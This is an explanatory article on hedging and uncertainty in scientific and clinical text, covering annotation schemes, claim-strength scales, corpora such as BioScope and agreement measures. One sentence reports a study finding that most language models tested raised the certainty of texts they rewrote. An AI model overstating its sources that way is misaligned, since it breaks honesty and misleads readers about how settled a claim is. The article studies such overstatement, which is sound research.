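# Hedging and uncertainty in text: annotating modality and detecting when tentative evidence is stated as certain

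## What hedging is and what it tells a reader

Hedging is the use of words such as "may", "possibly" and "suggests" to state a claim with less than full certainty. It is common in conversation and especially in scientific and medical writing, where writers often have some evidence for a claim but not enough to assert it outright. Linguists have studied hedges since the early 1970s. Computational researchers began studying them about thirty years later, because a program that collects facts from papers or patient records has to distinguish guesses from findings.

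Take an invented sentence, of the kind that closes many medical abstracts:

> These data suggest that drug X may reduce relapse in patients under 40.

Suppose a news story reports the sentence "These data suggest that Drug X may reduce relapse in patients under 40" as "Drug X reduces relapse". The story omits three qualifiers. "These data suggest" marked the claim as an inference from one set of results, "may" marked the effect as possible, and "in patients under 40" limited the claim to one group.

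Each omission makes the claim stronger, but in different ways. "Suggest" and "may" express how sure the writer is, while the age limit is part of what the writer is claiming. A writer could be certain that the drug works in people under 40 without being certain that it works in anyone older. *A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words* (Chen, Song and Heo, 2017) splits a scientific statement into a proposition and its epistemic status, meaning how well established the proposition is. Here the proposition is that drug X reduces relapse in patients under 40, and "these data suggest" and "may" give its status. A program that looks only for missing hedges would catch the change of status but miss the change of population.

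Strengthening means stating a claim with more certainty, more causal force or fewer conditions than its source, and weakening is the opposite. Both journalists and scientists strengthen claims. Chen and colleagues cite Horn (2001), who found that scientists often drop the original hedges when they paraphrase one another's papers. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *From 'May' to 'Is'* that most of the language models they tested raised the certainty of a text more often than they lowered it.

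### Where the idea comes from

The linguist George Lakoff named hedges while working on a different problem. Logicians treated sentences as either true or false, which Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, considered a convenient fiction. He cited experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider, whose subjects ranked robins as better examples of birds than chickens, and chickens as better examples than penguins. Lakoff argued that if category membership comes in degrees, then so does the truth of "A penguin is a bird".

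Lakoff formalised this with Lotfi Zadeh's fuzzy set theory, in which a thing belongs to a set to some degree between 0 and 1. He roughly estimated that an American man of 5'7" is tall to degree 0.3 and one of 5'11" to degree 0.8. A modifier changes those values. "Very" lowers them, so the man of 5'7" is very tall only to degree 0.1. "Sort of tall" fits people of middling height best and fits the really tall much less well. Similarly, "A robin is sort of a bird" is false because a robin is fully a bird, while "A chicken is sort of a bird" is true or close to it.

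Lakoff defined hedges as words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy", and his list includes "sort of", "loosely speaking", "very", "really" and "strictly speaking". This definition is wider than the modern one, and it concerns how well a description fits rather than how certain the speaker is. Someone can be quite certain that a chicken is sort of a bird. The modern sense appears late in the paper, almost as an aside, when Lakoff credits Robin Lakoff with observing that "I suppose that Harry is coming" is a hedged assertion. Whether Harry comes isn't fuzzy, but the speaker holds back from saying that he will.

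The applied linguist Ken Hyland worked out what this holding back does in research articles. Hyland (2005), in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, counts as a hedge any item or strategy that shows either a lack of commitment to the truth of a proposition or a wish not to express that commitment categorically. The second half of the definition matters, since it allows for a writer who is fairly sure and hedges anyway. He gives three reasons why scientists hedge:

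- **Accuracy.** "X may cause Y" can simply be the correct description of what anyone knows, where "X causes Y" would be wrong.
- **Self-protection.** Researchers build reputations on strong new claims, and a hedge limits the damage if the claim fails.
- **Courtesy to readers.** A flat assertion leaves colleagues nothing to do but accept it. "We suggest" offers the claim for their judgement.

A hedge doesn't show why the writer used it, and Hyland concedes that it is often impossible to identify a single motive for a given example. Watson and Crick opened their 1953 paper on DNA with the wish to "suggest a structure". Choi, Tan and colleagues (2012) use that sentence as an example of hedging in *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates*, and ask whether the two men really meant to be modest. If a news report had dropped "suggest", readers would have lost some politeness and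 perhaps little else. Dropping "may" from the drug sentence is more serious if the trial was small and the result shaky. A careful comparison of texts can show that a hedge is gone, but someone has to look at the evidence to judge how much that matters.

"These data suggest" also attributes the judgement to the data, although a person made the inference. Hyland found that scientists and engineers favour this construction, while writers in philosophy or marketing more readily write "I believe" or "we suspect". A biologist he interviewed said that researchers would rather say "the relationship lies in the data than our heads".

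Hedges are also common enough that readers can infer something from their absence. Hyland counted 14.6 hedges per 1,000 words in 56 articles from eight disciplines, or about 85 per article, with 20.0 per 1,000 words in marketing and 9.6 in physics. In another comparison, across three disciplines, he found them almost three times as common in research articles as in university textbooks. Textbooks mostly set out what a field already accepts, so their authors write that protein synthesis "occurs", without a hedge. The linguist Greg Myers, quoted by Choi and colleagues, wrote that an unhedged claim in a research article is probably not a statement of new knowledge. A reader used to these conventions will take "Drug X reduces relapse" for settled pharmacology, although the original sentence presented it as a new and provisional result.

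### The terms that annotators use

A hedge lowers the writer's commitment to a claim, while a booster raises it, as "clearly" does in "These data clearly show that drug X reduces relapse". The lists of hedges and boosters used in practice are short. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes "might", "perhaps" and "unclear" among its hedges, and "clearly", "definitely" and "undoubtedly" among its boosters. It does not count a word if a negation appears in the three words before it, because a phrase like "not clearly" does not strengthen a claim.

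A cue is the word or phrase that an annotator or a program marks as the signal of uncertainty. *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task* (Farkas, Vincze and colleagues, 2010), which describes a competition for programs that find hedges, lists the usual kinds: auxiliaries such as "may" and "could", verbs such as "suggest" and "appear", adjectives and adverbs such as "likely", and conjunctions such as "or". A conjunction is a cue when it leaves open which alternative is true, as in a radiology report that gives the diagnosis as "viral or reactive airways disease". Some cues are several words long. In "Mild bladder wall thickening raises the question of cystitis", the phrase "raises the question of" signals uncertainty as "suggests" would, though neither "raises" nor "question" is a hedge alone.

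The same word can signal a hedge in one sentence and not in another. *The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008), which describes a collection of more than 20,000 hand-annotated medical and biological sentences, gives the example of insect larvae that "usually appear" two days after their siblings. Here "appear" means "emerge" and expresses no doubt. A plain word search can't distinguish the two uses, so it is a poor way to count hedges.

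The scope of a cue is the stretch of the sentence that the cue makes uncertain. Under the BioScope rules annotators mark the shortest possible cue and the longest possible scope, and the scope always includes its cue. With angle brackets around cues and round brackets around scopes, the drug sentence comes out like this:

> These data (\<suggest\> that drug X (\<may\> reduce relapse in patients under 40)).

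One scope sits inside the other, so the claim that the drug reduces relapse is uncertain in two ways. The effect is only possible, and that possibility is itself inferred. The words "these data" correctly fall outside both scopes, because the existence of the data is not in doubt. Scope is useful in sentences that mix fact and conjecture. In the bladder example, the thickening is an observation and only the cystitis is in doubt, so a program that discarded the whole sentence as uncertain would lose a finding. Farkas and colleagues explain that the annotators drew scopes wide so that whatever remained outside could usually be treated as fact.

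All these marks express epistemic modality, the part of meaning that conveys how likely or well supported a proposition is, given what the speaker knows. The "may" in "It may be raining" is epistemic, while the "may" in "You may leave now" gives permission and expresses no doubt. In *Cross-Genre and Cross-Domain Detection of Semantic Uncertainty*, Szarvas, Vincze and colleagues (2012) distinguish uncertain statements, which the reader lacks the information to judge true or false, from assertions, which the reader takes as true, and denials, which the reader takes as false. They also divide uncertainty into subtypes, including conditional statements.

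### Expressed certainty, truth and a model's confidence

The subject here is expressed certainty, or how sure a text sounds. It is easy to confuse with whether the claim is true or, if a language model wrote the text, with how confident the model is. Belem and colleagues distinguish the three.

Suppose a large trial later shows that drug X does reduce relapse at every age. The news story would be true, but it would still have overstated the original paper, whose authors did not know or claim this. Conversely, a story that kept every hedge of a badly mistaken paper would faithfully report something false. Confident wording alone therefore does not prove overstatement, as *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) notes in passing. "Drug X reduces relapse" would accurately report a paper that had said exactly that, so judging whether the sentence is too strong requires comparing it with its source.

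A model's confidence in its own answers is a separate quantity, which researchers usually estimate by asking the model the same question repeatedly. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) collected further answers to each question and checked how many of them contradicted each sentence of the original answer. Fewer contradictions meant higher confidence. They then averaged these scores over all the sentences in which the model had used a given hedge, such as "I think". This test is lenient because it lets a model attach its own level of confidence to "perhaps", as long as it does so consistently.

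The 13 models Liu and Cohan tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, managed this only in part. An average from one set of questions predicted a model's confidence on similar questions with an error of 0.08 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different kind of question, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. The models seemed to rank their hedges consistently across tasks, but for most of them, much of that consistency came from the contrast between using a hedge and using none. Without the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

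Readers evidently take a hedge to mean a range of probabilities rather than a single one. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages how likely a model seemed to think its answer was to be correct, and let them reply with a range. In English, the average range was 23 percentage points wide. The confidence readers perceived also did not match the models' internal confidence, though the study used small to medium-sized models and mostly multiple-choice questions.

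A summary or rewrite should match the source's level of certainty, not the model's own confidence. If a paper says that drug X "may" work, a summary of it should also say "may", even if the model has excellent evidence from other texts that the drug works.

### Scoring detectors and annotators

Studies of hedging report their results in a few standard measures, most of which exist because hedged sentences are a minority. In the biological test set of the 2010 competition, 790 of 5,003 sentences (about 16%) were uncertain. A program that labeled every sentence certain would be right 84% of the time but never find a hedge.

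Precision and recall expose that program. Precision is the share of the sentences it flags that really are hedged. Recall is the share of the hedged sentences that it flags. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A better program might flag 800 of the 5,003 sentences, 600 of them correctly. Its precision would be 600/800, or 0.75, its recall 600/790, or 0.76, and its F1 about 0.75. The lazy program has a recall of zero and therefore an F1 of zero. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a program cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or only a few obvious cases.

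F1 takes the human labels as correct, which raises the question of how far the humans agree. Raw agreement misleads for the same reason that raw accuracy does. Say two people read the same 100 sentences and each marks 10 as hedged, but only 2 of their choices coincide. They agree on those 2 and on 82 sentences that neither marked, which makes 84% agreement. That sounds respectable for two people who disagree about nearly every hedge. Cohen's kappa corrects for it by asking how much agreement would arise by chance:

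kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each mark a tenth of the sentences at random will agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%, of them. With an observed agreement of 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If each person marked half the sentences, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 84% would give a kappa of 0.68.

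Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea but measures disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with more than two annotators and with missing data. On an ordered scale, it can also count small disagreements less than large ones, which suits ratings of how certain a text sounds.

Agreement between annotators varies a good deal with the task. Two annotators working for Choi and colleagues sorted 200 sentences from scientific abstracts and newspapers into certain, uncertain and not a proper sentence, and reached a kappa of 0.67. They disagreed, for example, about a report that cassava production had risen "more than threefold", because one of them thought "more than" made the sentence uncertain. Belem and colleagues gave 129 people the harder task of judging which of two versions of a text sounded more certain and by how much,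 and got an alpha of only about 0.25. The two figures come from different texts and different scales, so comparing them is only a rough guide, but it seems easier to agree that a sentence contains a hedge than to agree on how sure it sounds. One person's judgement of whether a rewrite sounds more certain than its source is weak evidence until several others have given theirs.

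## Possible, conditional and suggestive statements

"Suggest", "may" and "in patients under 40" limit the claim in the drug sentence in different ways. Researchers have devised several schemes for classifying such expressions, but some of the same terms mean different things in different schemes. "Conditional", for example, can refer to an if-clause, a causal claim containing "might", or a symptom that occurs only when the patient climbs stairs. Anyone comparing the studies therefore has to check how each one defines its terms.

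### Undecided and hypothetical statements

Szarvas and colleagues wanted to train programs across biology papers, news and Wikipedia articles, which annotators had marked up under different rules, so they needed a common set of categories. They set aside vagueness caused by omitted information, such as who holds an opinion, and divided the remaining uncertain statements into epistemic and hypothetical.

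"It may be raining" is epistemic. The speaker does not know whether it is raining, and the sentence makes that plain. A hypothetical statement also leaves its proposition open, but somebody, possibly the speaker, may already know the answer. There are four types:

- Doxastic statements report a belief: "He believes that the Earth is flat."
- Investigation statements name something under study: "We examined the role of NF-kappa B in protein activation."
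- Condition statements make one thing depend on another: "If it rains, we'll stay in."
- Dynamic statements concern duties, abilities, circumstances, wishes or plans: "I have to go."

The split is needed because a speaker cannot make an epistemic statement while being sure of the opposite. "It may be raining, but I know it isn't" is a contradiction, whereas "He believes that the Earth is flat, but it isn't" makes sense. Investigation statements are like the second example. Authors usually write "We examined whether drug X reduces relapse" after the trial, when they know the result. If the result was negative, a summary that turns this sentence into "Drug X may reduce relapse" is wrong. A program with a single label for uncertainty would give both sentences that label and miss the error.

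Szarvas and colleagues call their classification tentative, and "suggest" doesn't fit it well. They list "suggest" as epistemic, together with "seem" and "appear", but a writer can say "The early data suggest that drug X reduces relapse, but we now know that it doesn't". By their own test, that makes "suggest" closer to "believes" than to "may". This rarely causes problems in practice, because someone who writes "these data suggest" in an abstract normally leans towards the conclusion.

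The team marked 9,546 cues in about 43,000 sentences, and 62% were epistemic. The mix of types depended heavily on the kind of text. Doxastic cues such as "believe" and "allege" made up just over a quarter of the cues in news and Wikipedia articles but under 8% in biology, while nearly nine in ten investigation cues came from biology. The team did not annotate dynamic statements, reasoning that they matter less outside the news.

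### What "may", "if" and "suggest" do to a claim

"May" marks a proposition as compatible with what the writer knows. It gives little indication of how likely the proposition is, so "Drug X may reduce relapse" could come from someone who expects the drug to work or from someone who thinks it unlikely to. The "may" of permission counts as dynamic, and some sentences can be read as expressing either permission or possibility, such as "Patients may stop taking drug X after six weeks". On a medicine leaflet, "may cause headaches" usually means that the drug does cause headaches in some people, and the writer is unsure only about which patients will be affected.

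A conditional statement commits the writer to a link between two claims, but not to either claim. Someone who thinks drug X is useless could still agree that "if drug X reduces relapse, hospitals will save money." A report that the drug "will save hospitals money" drops the condition and states as fact what the source only supposed.

In "We tested if drug X reduces relapse", "if" means "whether", and the sentence is an investigation statement. Szarvas and colleagues put "if" under investigation in their general list of cue words, but it marked an investigation only 23 times in the news and Wikipedia texts, whereas it was by far the most common condition cue, with 418 occurrences. Many uses of "if" express no uncertainty. In bioinformatics papers it often introduces a definition, as in "a number is even if it is divisible by two", and the annotators left these uses unmarked.

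An if-clause can also limit a claim in the same way as a prepositional phrase. "Drug X reduces relapse if the patient is under 40" and "Drug X reduces relapse in patients under 40" both restrict the claim to patients under 40, but only the first contains a word, "if", that an annotator might mark as a condition cue.

A writer who uses "suggest" reports evidence for a conclusion but leaves the conclusion open. "These data suggest that drug X reduces relapse, but a larger trial found no effect" is coherent. Replacing "suggest" with "show" makes the sentence incoherent, because "show" commits the writer to the conclusion. Usually "show" asserts the conclusion, so negation removes the commitment, as in "The data do not show that drug X reduces relapse". But "The data do not show how drug X reduces relapse" still commits the writer to the effect, because the sentence presupposes it. In either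 case, a journalist who replaces "suggest" with "show" strengthens the claim, even though both verbs attribute it to the data.

"Indicate" lies between the two. Szarvas and colleagues found that it mostly meant "suggest" in abstracts and "signal" in full papers on the same topics. A change from "suggest" to "indicate" is therefore hard to judge without reading the passage.

### The strength of a causal claim

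For someone checking health news, the type of uncertainty may matter less than whether a correlation has been reported as a cause. To track this, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, rated the main claims of papers, press releases and news stories on a seven-point scale. They applied it to observational studies, in which causes are hard to establish. If people who drink wine have more of some disease, the wine may cause the disease, the disease may lead people to drink, or a third factor may cause both.

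The scale runs from no stated relationship to an unconditional causal claim. In its examples, "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is correlational, "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" is conditionally causal, and "drinking wine increases cancer risk" is unconditionally causal. If a text made both a weaker and a stronger statement, the stronger one counted.

*An NLP Analysis of Exaggerated Claims in Science News* (Li, Zhang and Yu, 2017) used the same data to train a program and reduced the seven levels to four. Almost half of the 1,727 statements were at the top level, which left the other groups small. It dropped level 0, which had two examples, and merged "linked to" with correlation because their meanings are close. It also merged "may cause" with "can cause". *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* (Wright and Augenstein,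 2021) kept the four levels but renumbered them 0 to 3. The table applies all three versions to drug X.

| Kind of statement | Wording | Sumner and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Wright and Augenstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relationship mentioned | "We studied drug X and relapse" | 0 | dropped | dropped |
| Statement of no relationship | "Drug X has no effect on relapse" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correlation | "Drug X is associated with less relapse" | 2 | 2 | 1 |
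| Ambiguous | "Drug X is linked to less relapse" | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Conditional causation | "Drug X might reduce relapse" | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| "Can" | "Drug X can reduce relapse" | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Causation | "Drug X reduces relapse" | 6 | 6 | 3 |

A "2" is therefore a correlation in the first two versions and a hedged causal claim in the third.

Merging "may" and "can" also loses a distinction. "Drug X may reduce relapse" leaves open whether the drug works at all, while "Drug X can reduce relapse" means that it is able to. Li and colleagues cite Liberman (2011), who found that biomedical scientists observe this distinction and science journalists seem not to. That is a fair reason to merge the levels for news, but the four-level version then cannot record when a journalist changes "may" to "can", which a scientist would notice.

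In this scale, a "conditional" causal statement expresses some doubt, usually through "may", "might" or "could", whether or not it contains an if-clause. Szarvas and colleagues would call most of these statements epistemic.

Claim strength also differs from certainty, because the scale combines the kind of relationship with the writer's confidence in it. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (Wright, Pei and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example. A paper reported that a higher intake of magnesium "is associated with a reduced risk of stroke" and other conditions. A news story wrote that the findings "suggest" that eating more magnesium-rich foods "may have health benefits". A tweet then said that magnesium "saves lives". The claim grew stronger at each step, and the three versions would be levels 2, 4 and 6 on the scale of Sumner and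 colleagues. Of these three passages, only the one from the news story contains hedges ("suggest" and "may"), so it sounds more cautious than the paper while making a stronger kind of claim.

Li and colleagues also looked for hedging words from the BioScope collection in their training statements. They found at least one in 71% of the journal statements at the top, causal level, and in 58% of those from press releases and news. These figures probably overstate real hedging, since a word search also picks up uses that aren't hedges, and Wright and Augenstein point out that most of the statements are paraphrases of the original sentences. Even so, a statement can evidently contain "suggest" or "indicate" and still count as fully causal. In the drug sentence, dropping "may" would move the claim towards level 6. Dropping only "these data suggest" would leave it at level 4, and dropping the age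 limit would not change the level either.

### Problems in a patient's notes

For doctors' notes, a more practical question is whether the patient has the problem mentioned. Entrants in the 2010 i2b2/VA challenge, a competition for programs that read clinical text, had to assign one of six labels to every medical problem in a set of hospital notes. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark for language models, still includes the task with these definitions. The examples come from the i2b2 data as reproduced in *Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025).

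| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The patient has the problem | "the patient became hypoxic" |
| Absent | The patient does not have it | "no evidence of diarrhea" |
| Possible | The patient may have it, but the note expresses uncertainty | "likely embolic from carotid artery" |
| Conditional | The patient has it only under certain conditions | "short of breath with one flight of stairs" |
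| Hypothetical | The patient may develop it | Painkillers to take as needed for "pain" |
| Not associated with the patient | Somebody else has it | A mother's heart attack in her fifties |

The conditional label here involves no doubt. The doctor is sure that the patient gets breathless on the stairs, and an annotator following the rules of Szarvas and colleagues would mark nothing. An if-clause usually gets a different label. *A context-blocks model for identifying clinical relationships in patient records* gives an example in which a note recommends a follow-up "if the patient is symptomatic", and "symptomatic" is labelled hypothetical.

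The label for an event described with "may" depends on time. The relapse is labelled possible in "she may have relapsed" and hypothetical in "she may relapse", though Szarvas and colleagues treat both as epistemic. A condition still being tested for, such as a Bartonella infection with blood tests pending, also counts as possible, although Szarvas and colleagues have a separate investigation type for matters under study.

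The annotators also had difficulty with the boundaries between labels. *Improving Classification of Medical Assertions in Clinical Notes* (Kim, Riloff and Meystre, 2011) reports that the guidelines defined problems associated with allergies as conditional, presumably because an allergic patient reacts only on exposure. But Clark, Aberdeen and colleagues, in *Determining Assertion Status for Medical Problems in Clinical Records*, found that annotators labelled allergies sometimes as conditional and sometimes as present, with no clear reason for the difference. Conditional problems also made up less than 1% of the total. Kocaman and colleagues, who work for a company that sells clinical software, left the label out when they trained their language model because they considered it too hard to separate from hypothetical.

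An if-clause can mention something that is already true. Clark and colleagues' program wrongly classified the problems in the instruction "If problems with speech or weakness worsen, go immediately to an emergency room" as hypothetical. The patient already had the problems, and only their worsening was hypothetical.

A nearby hedge can cause a program to mislabel a problem in the same way. *ClinicalBench* (2026) tests systems that answer questions from hospital records. It used a program to sort problems into similar classes, and physicians checked a sample of 189. In 11 of the 20 errors they found, the program had labelled a problem possible because "likely" or "concerning for" stood near it, but the physicians judged the problem to be present. The hedge may have applied to something else in the sentence, such as the cause, or the physicians may have read "likely" as a working diagnosis.

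The difficulty arises partly because the i2b2 scheme allows only one label per problem. "No strokes in other family members" is both a denial and a statement about somebody else, so the guidelines needed an order of priority. In this case, the label for somebody else takes precedence. Microsoft Azure's *Assertion detection* documents a commercial service that avoids the conflict by recording certainty, conditionality and the person concerned separately. The service keeps the i2b2 meanings of conditional and hypothetical.

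### Six aspects of a scientific finding

Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, also separated things that other schemes combine. They asked annotators which of six aspects a scientific finding mentions and, for each one, whether the wording is certain or uncertain:

- NUMBER concerns specific quantities. "Approximately 250 individuals" is uncertain.
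- EXTENT concerns proportions or the size of a change, as in "a moderate increase".
- PROBABILITY concerns whether something happens or is associated with something else, as in "could possibly cure cancer".
- CONDITION concerns the circumstances under which the finding holds.
- FRAMING concerns how the scientist or journalist presents the finding. "We suspect" is uncertain and "we conclude" is certain.
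- SUGGESTION concerns implications or future actions, as in "Patients probably need more medicine".

Szarvas and colleagues treat a condition as a type of uncertainty. Pei and Jurgens ask the two questions separately, so they treat a condition as a part of the claim that may or may not be uncertain. In "Cancer could be cured if the medicine can be made shelf-stable", the condition is uncertain because nobody knows whether the medicine can be made that way. "In patients under 40" is a condition stated with complete certainty. Annotators marked fewer than 10% of conditions as uncertain. Pei and Jurgens's scheme is therefore better suited to the drug sentence and its age limit.

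SUGGESTION is the most misleading of the six names. It means a recommendation, whereas the verb in "these data suggest" belongs under FRAMING, with "we suspect". Pei and Jurgens equate SUGGESTION with the dynamic type of Szarvas and colleagues, whose example was "I have to go". A recommendation can be firm even when the science behind it is uncertain, as in "The scientists need to do more research to understand the effect of A on B".

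Sumner and colleagues rated recommendations on a separate scale from causal claims. The scale has four levels: no advice, implicit advice, explicit advice to someone other than the public, and explicit advice to the public. One of their examples of implicit advice begins "these findings suggest" and names the age that "may be the best bet for childhood obesity prevention". This wording hedges the inference and only implies the advice. A press release that changed it to "Parents should act before the age of ten" would make the inference sound more certain and the advice explicit.

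### How the labels correspond

The following table shows the labels that the definitions give to the three parts of the drug sentence and to some related wordings. The i2b2 scheme covers only problems in a patient's notes, so its column uses the nearest clinical equivalent where there is one.

| Wording | Szarvas and colleagues | Claim strength (Sumner and colleagues) | i2b2 | Pei and Jurgens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
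| "may reduce relapse" (drug sentence) | Epistemic | Conditional causation, 4 | Possible ("she may have relapsed") | PROBABILITY, uncertain |
| "These data suggest" (drug sentence) | Epistemic | No level of its own | Possible ("the scan suggests a relapse") | FRAMING, uncertain |
| "in patients under 40" (drug sentence) | No cue | No effect on the level | No equivalent | CONDITION, certain |
| The whole drug sentence | Two epistemic cues | Conditional causation, 4 | Does not apply, as it describes no patient | Uncertain PROBABILITY and FRAMING, certain CONDITION |
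| "Drug X reduces relapse" (news story) | No cue | Causation, 6 | Does not apply | PROBABILITY, certain |
| "If she relapses, restart drug X" | Condition | No level | Hypothetical | CONDITION and SUGGESTION |
| "She gets breathless on the stairs" | No cue | No level | Conditional | CONDITION, certain |
| "We examined whether drug X reduces relapse" | Investigation | No relationship stated, 0 | Possible (a pending test) | No clear equivalent |
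| "Patients should take drug X" | Dynamic | Separate scale for advice | No equivalent | SUGGESTION |

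## Corpora annotated by hand

Researchers test such categories by asking people to apply them to real text. This produces an annotated corpus, a collection of documents with people's labels attached. Programs learn to find hedges from these corpora, so inconsistent labels affect both the programs and their scores.

The main corpora differ in what the annotators labelled. Annotators marked words in BioScope, labelled events in Genia Event and FactBank, and rated whole statements in studies of graded certainty.

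### Marking words: BioScope

BioScope contains 20,924 sentences from 1,954 radiology reports, 1,273 abstracts of biology papers and nine full papers. About 13% of the sentences in the radiology reports are hedged, compared with 18% in the abstracts and 19% in the full papers. Vincze and colleagues counted a statement as speculative if it presents something as possible without stating whether it is true. They used a single level of uncertainty, so they marked "may" and "probably" the same way.

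Two linguistics students annotated every text separately and were not allowed to discuss it. Veronika Vincze, who had written the rules and trained the students, settled their disagreements. She revised the rules several times as new problems came up, but always kept the rule of marking the shortest cue and the longest scope. Vincze (2010) explains in *Speculation and negation annotation in natural language texts* that scopes could never cross, although one could sit inside another, as in the drug sentence.

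How far a scope extends depends mostly on the grammar of the cue:

| Cue | Scope | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verb or auxiliary | From the cue to the end of the clause | These findings (\<might\> be chronic) |
| Adjective before a noun | The noun phrase that follows | (\<possible\> pyelonephritis) with elevated fever |
| Adjective after "is" | The whole sentence | (Atelectasis in the right mid zone is, however, \<possible\>) |
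| Sentence adverb | The whole sentence | (The chimaeric oncoprotein \<probably\> affects cell survival) |
| Conjunction | Everything it joins | (fever, cough \<or\> itches) |
| Passive verb | The clause, including its subject | (A small amount of adenopathy \<cannot be\> completely \<excluded\>) |
| Raising verb, such as "seem" | The clause, including its subject | (The treatment \<seems\> to be successful) |

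The scope of a verb normally excludes its subject, but the last two rows are exceptions. The subject of a raising verb belongs in meaning to the verb that follows. "It seems that the treatment is successful" and "The treatment seems to be successful" mean the same thing. In the first sentence, "the treatment" comes after the cue and falls inside its scope, so the annotators included it in the scope in the second sentence too.

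In "Drug X may reduce relapse", the scope of the hedge starts at "may", while in "Drug X appears to reduce relapse" it covers the whole sentence. A program that compared only the extent of the scopes would report a difference, although both sentences present the same effect as uncertain.

In the sentence about atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the cue is "possible", an adjective after "is", so the scope is the whole sentence. "However" expresses no doubt and isn't part of what the radiologist is unsure about. It is inside the scope only because the annotators had to mark an unbroken stretch of text.

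"A small amount of adenopathy cannot be completely excluded" takes more thought. Adenopathy is a swelling of the lymph nodes, and "cannot" is normally a negative word. But the radiologist isn't denying that there is adenopathy. To exclude it would be to deny it, so someone who cannot exclude it is leaving it open. The annotators therefore marked speculation, in three steps:

1. They chose "cannot be excluded" as the cue, because neither "cannot" nor "excluded" expresses the possibility alone.
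2. They left "completely" out of the cue, since the phrase is a hedge without it.
3. They extended the scope to the left to take in "a small amount of adenopathy". In the active version, "We cannot exclude a small amount of adenopathy", those words would follow the verb and fall within its scope anyway.

A program that only looked for negative words would record that this patient has no adenopathy. A summary that stated this would present an unresolved question as a negative finding.

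A third sentence, from biology, contains both a negation and a hedge: "Repression did not seem to involve another factor". "Seem" is a raising verb, so its scope is the whole sentence. The scope of "not" would normally begin at "not" and run to the end, taking in the cue "seem" but not the subject. "Seem" would then sit inside the narrower scope, leaving the wider one without a cue clearly its own. The annotators avoided this by extending the scope of "not" to the whole sentence as well. With square brackets around the negative cue, the result is:

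> ((Repression did \[not\] \<seem\> to involve another factor)).

To measure agreement, Vincze and colleagues treated one student's marks as correct and calculated the F1 of the other's. These are the results, as percentages:

| | Radiology reports | Abstracts | Full papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge cue | 84.0 | 79.1 | 77.6 |
| Exact scope of a hedge cue | 81.9 | 76.7 | 62.5 |
| Negation cue | 90.7 | 91.5 | 79.4 |
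| Exact scope of a negation cue | 76.3 | 92.5 | 70.9 |

The student annotators agreed better on negation cues than on hedge cues in every kind of text. There are fewer ways to express negation than uncertainty, and hedge words more often have other uses. For example, "or" signals uncertainty in 98% of its occurrences in the radiology reports but in only 9% in the abstracts. Sentences in scientific papers are also longer, which makes it easier to disagree about where a cue's scope ends.

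The scope figures overstate agreement because they cover only the cues that both students had found, as Vincze and colleagues explain on the corpus's home page. Multiplying the agreement rates for cues and scopes gives the agreement on both together. For hedges, this is about 69% in radiology reports, 61% in abstracts and just under half in full papers, of which there were only nine.

In the full papers, the student who had analysed more scientific text reached an F1 of 91% against the final hedge cues and the other student reached 81%, so experience evidently helped. Vincze had settled only the disagreements, so the final labels could contain errors that both students had made. The team therefore compared her annotation with theirs on 200 examples from each kind of text where the students had agreed. She matched them on more than 99% of the hedge cues. That rules out many shared slips, but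 she had also trained both students, so the check was not fully independent.

### Labelling events: Genia Event

Biologists who search papers by computer mostly want to know whether a particular event occurred, such as one protein activating another. Kim, Ohta and Tsujii released Genia Event in 2008 to support such searches. Its annotators identified as many biological events as they could in each abstract and labelled each one as certain, probable or doubtful, and as existing or not. They did not mark cues or scopes.

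BioScope and Genia Event share many abstracts. Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues (2011) compared the two corpora's annotations on 8,942 sentences in *Linguistic scope-based and biological event-based speculation and negation annotations*. Of the 1,475 events that Genia's annotators had called probable, 1,295 (88%) fell at least partly within a speculative scope in BioScope. However, 5,056 events fell at least partly within such scopes, and Genia's annotators had called only 26% of them probable.

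The paper gives an overall agreement rate of 48% for speculation and negation together, which appears to be an F1 score. The two corpora agreed on about 32% of the events that either one marked.

Most of the mismatch comes from events inside other events. In one abstract, researchers write that their data "suggest" that changes in a protein complex are "a key molecular mechanism" for increasing the transcription of a gene and "may underlie" a further effect. Genia's annotators found six events in the sentence. They labelled two as probable (being the mechanism and underlying the effect) and treated the other four as certain (the changes, the increase, the transcription and the further effect). BioScope puts all six within the scope of "suggest", because its scopes are as wide as possible.

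The drug sentence works the same way. "Relapse" falls inside the scopes of both "suggest" and "may", but only the reduction is in doubt. Under Genia's approach, an annotator would label the reduction probable and not mark the relapse as uncertain, which is closer to how a reader would understand the sentence.

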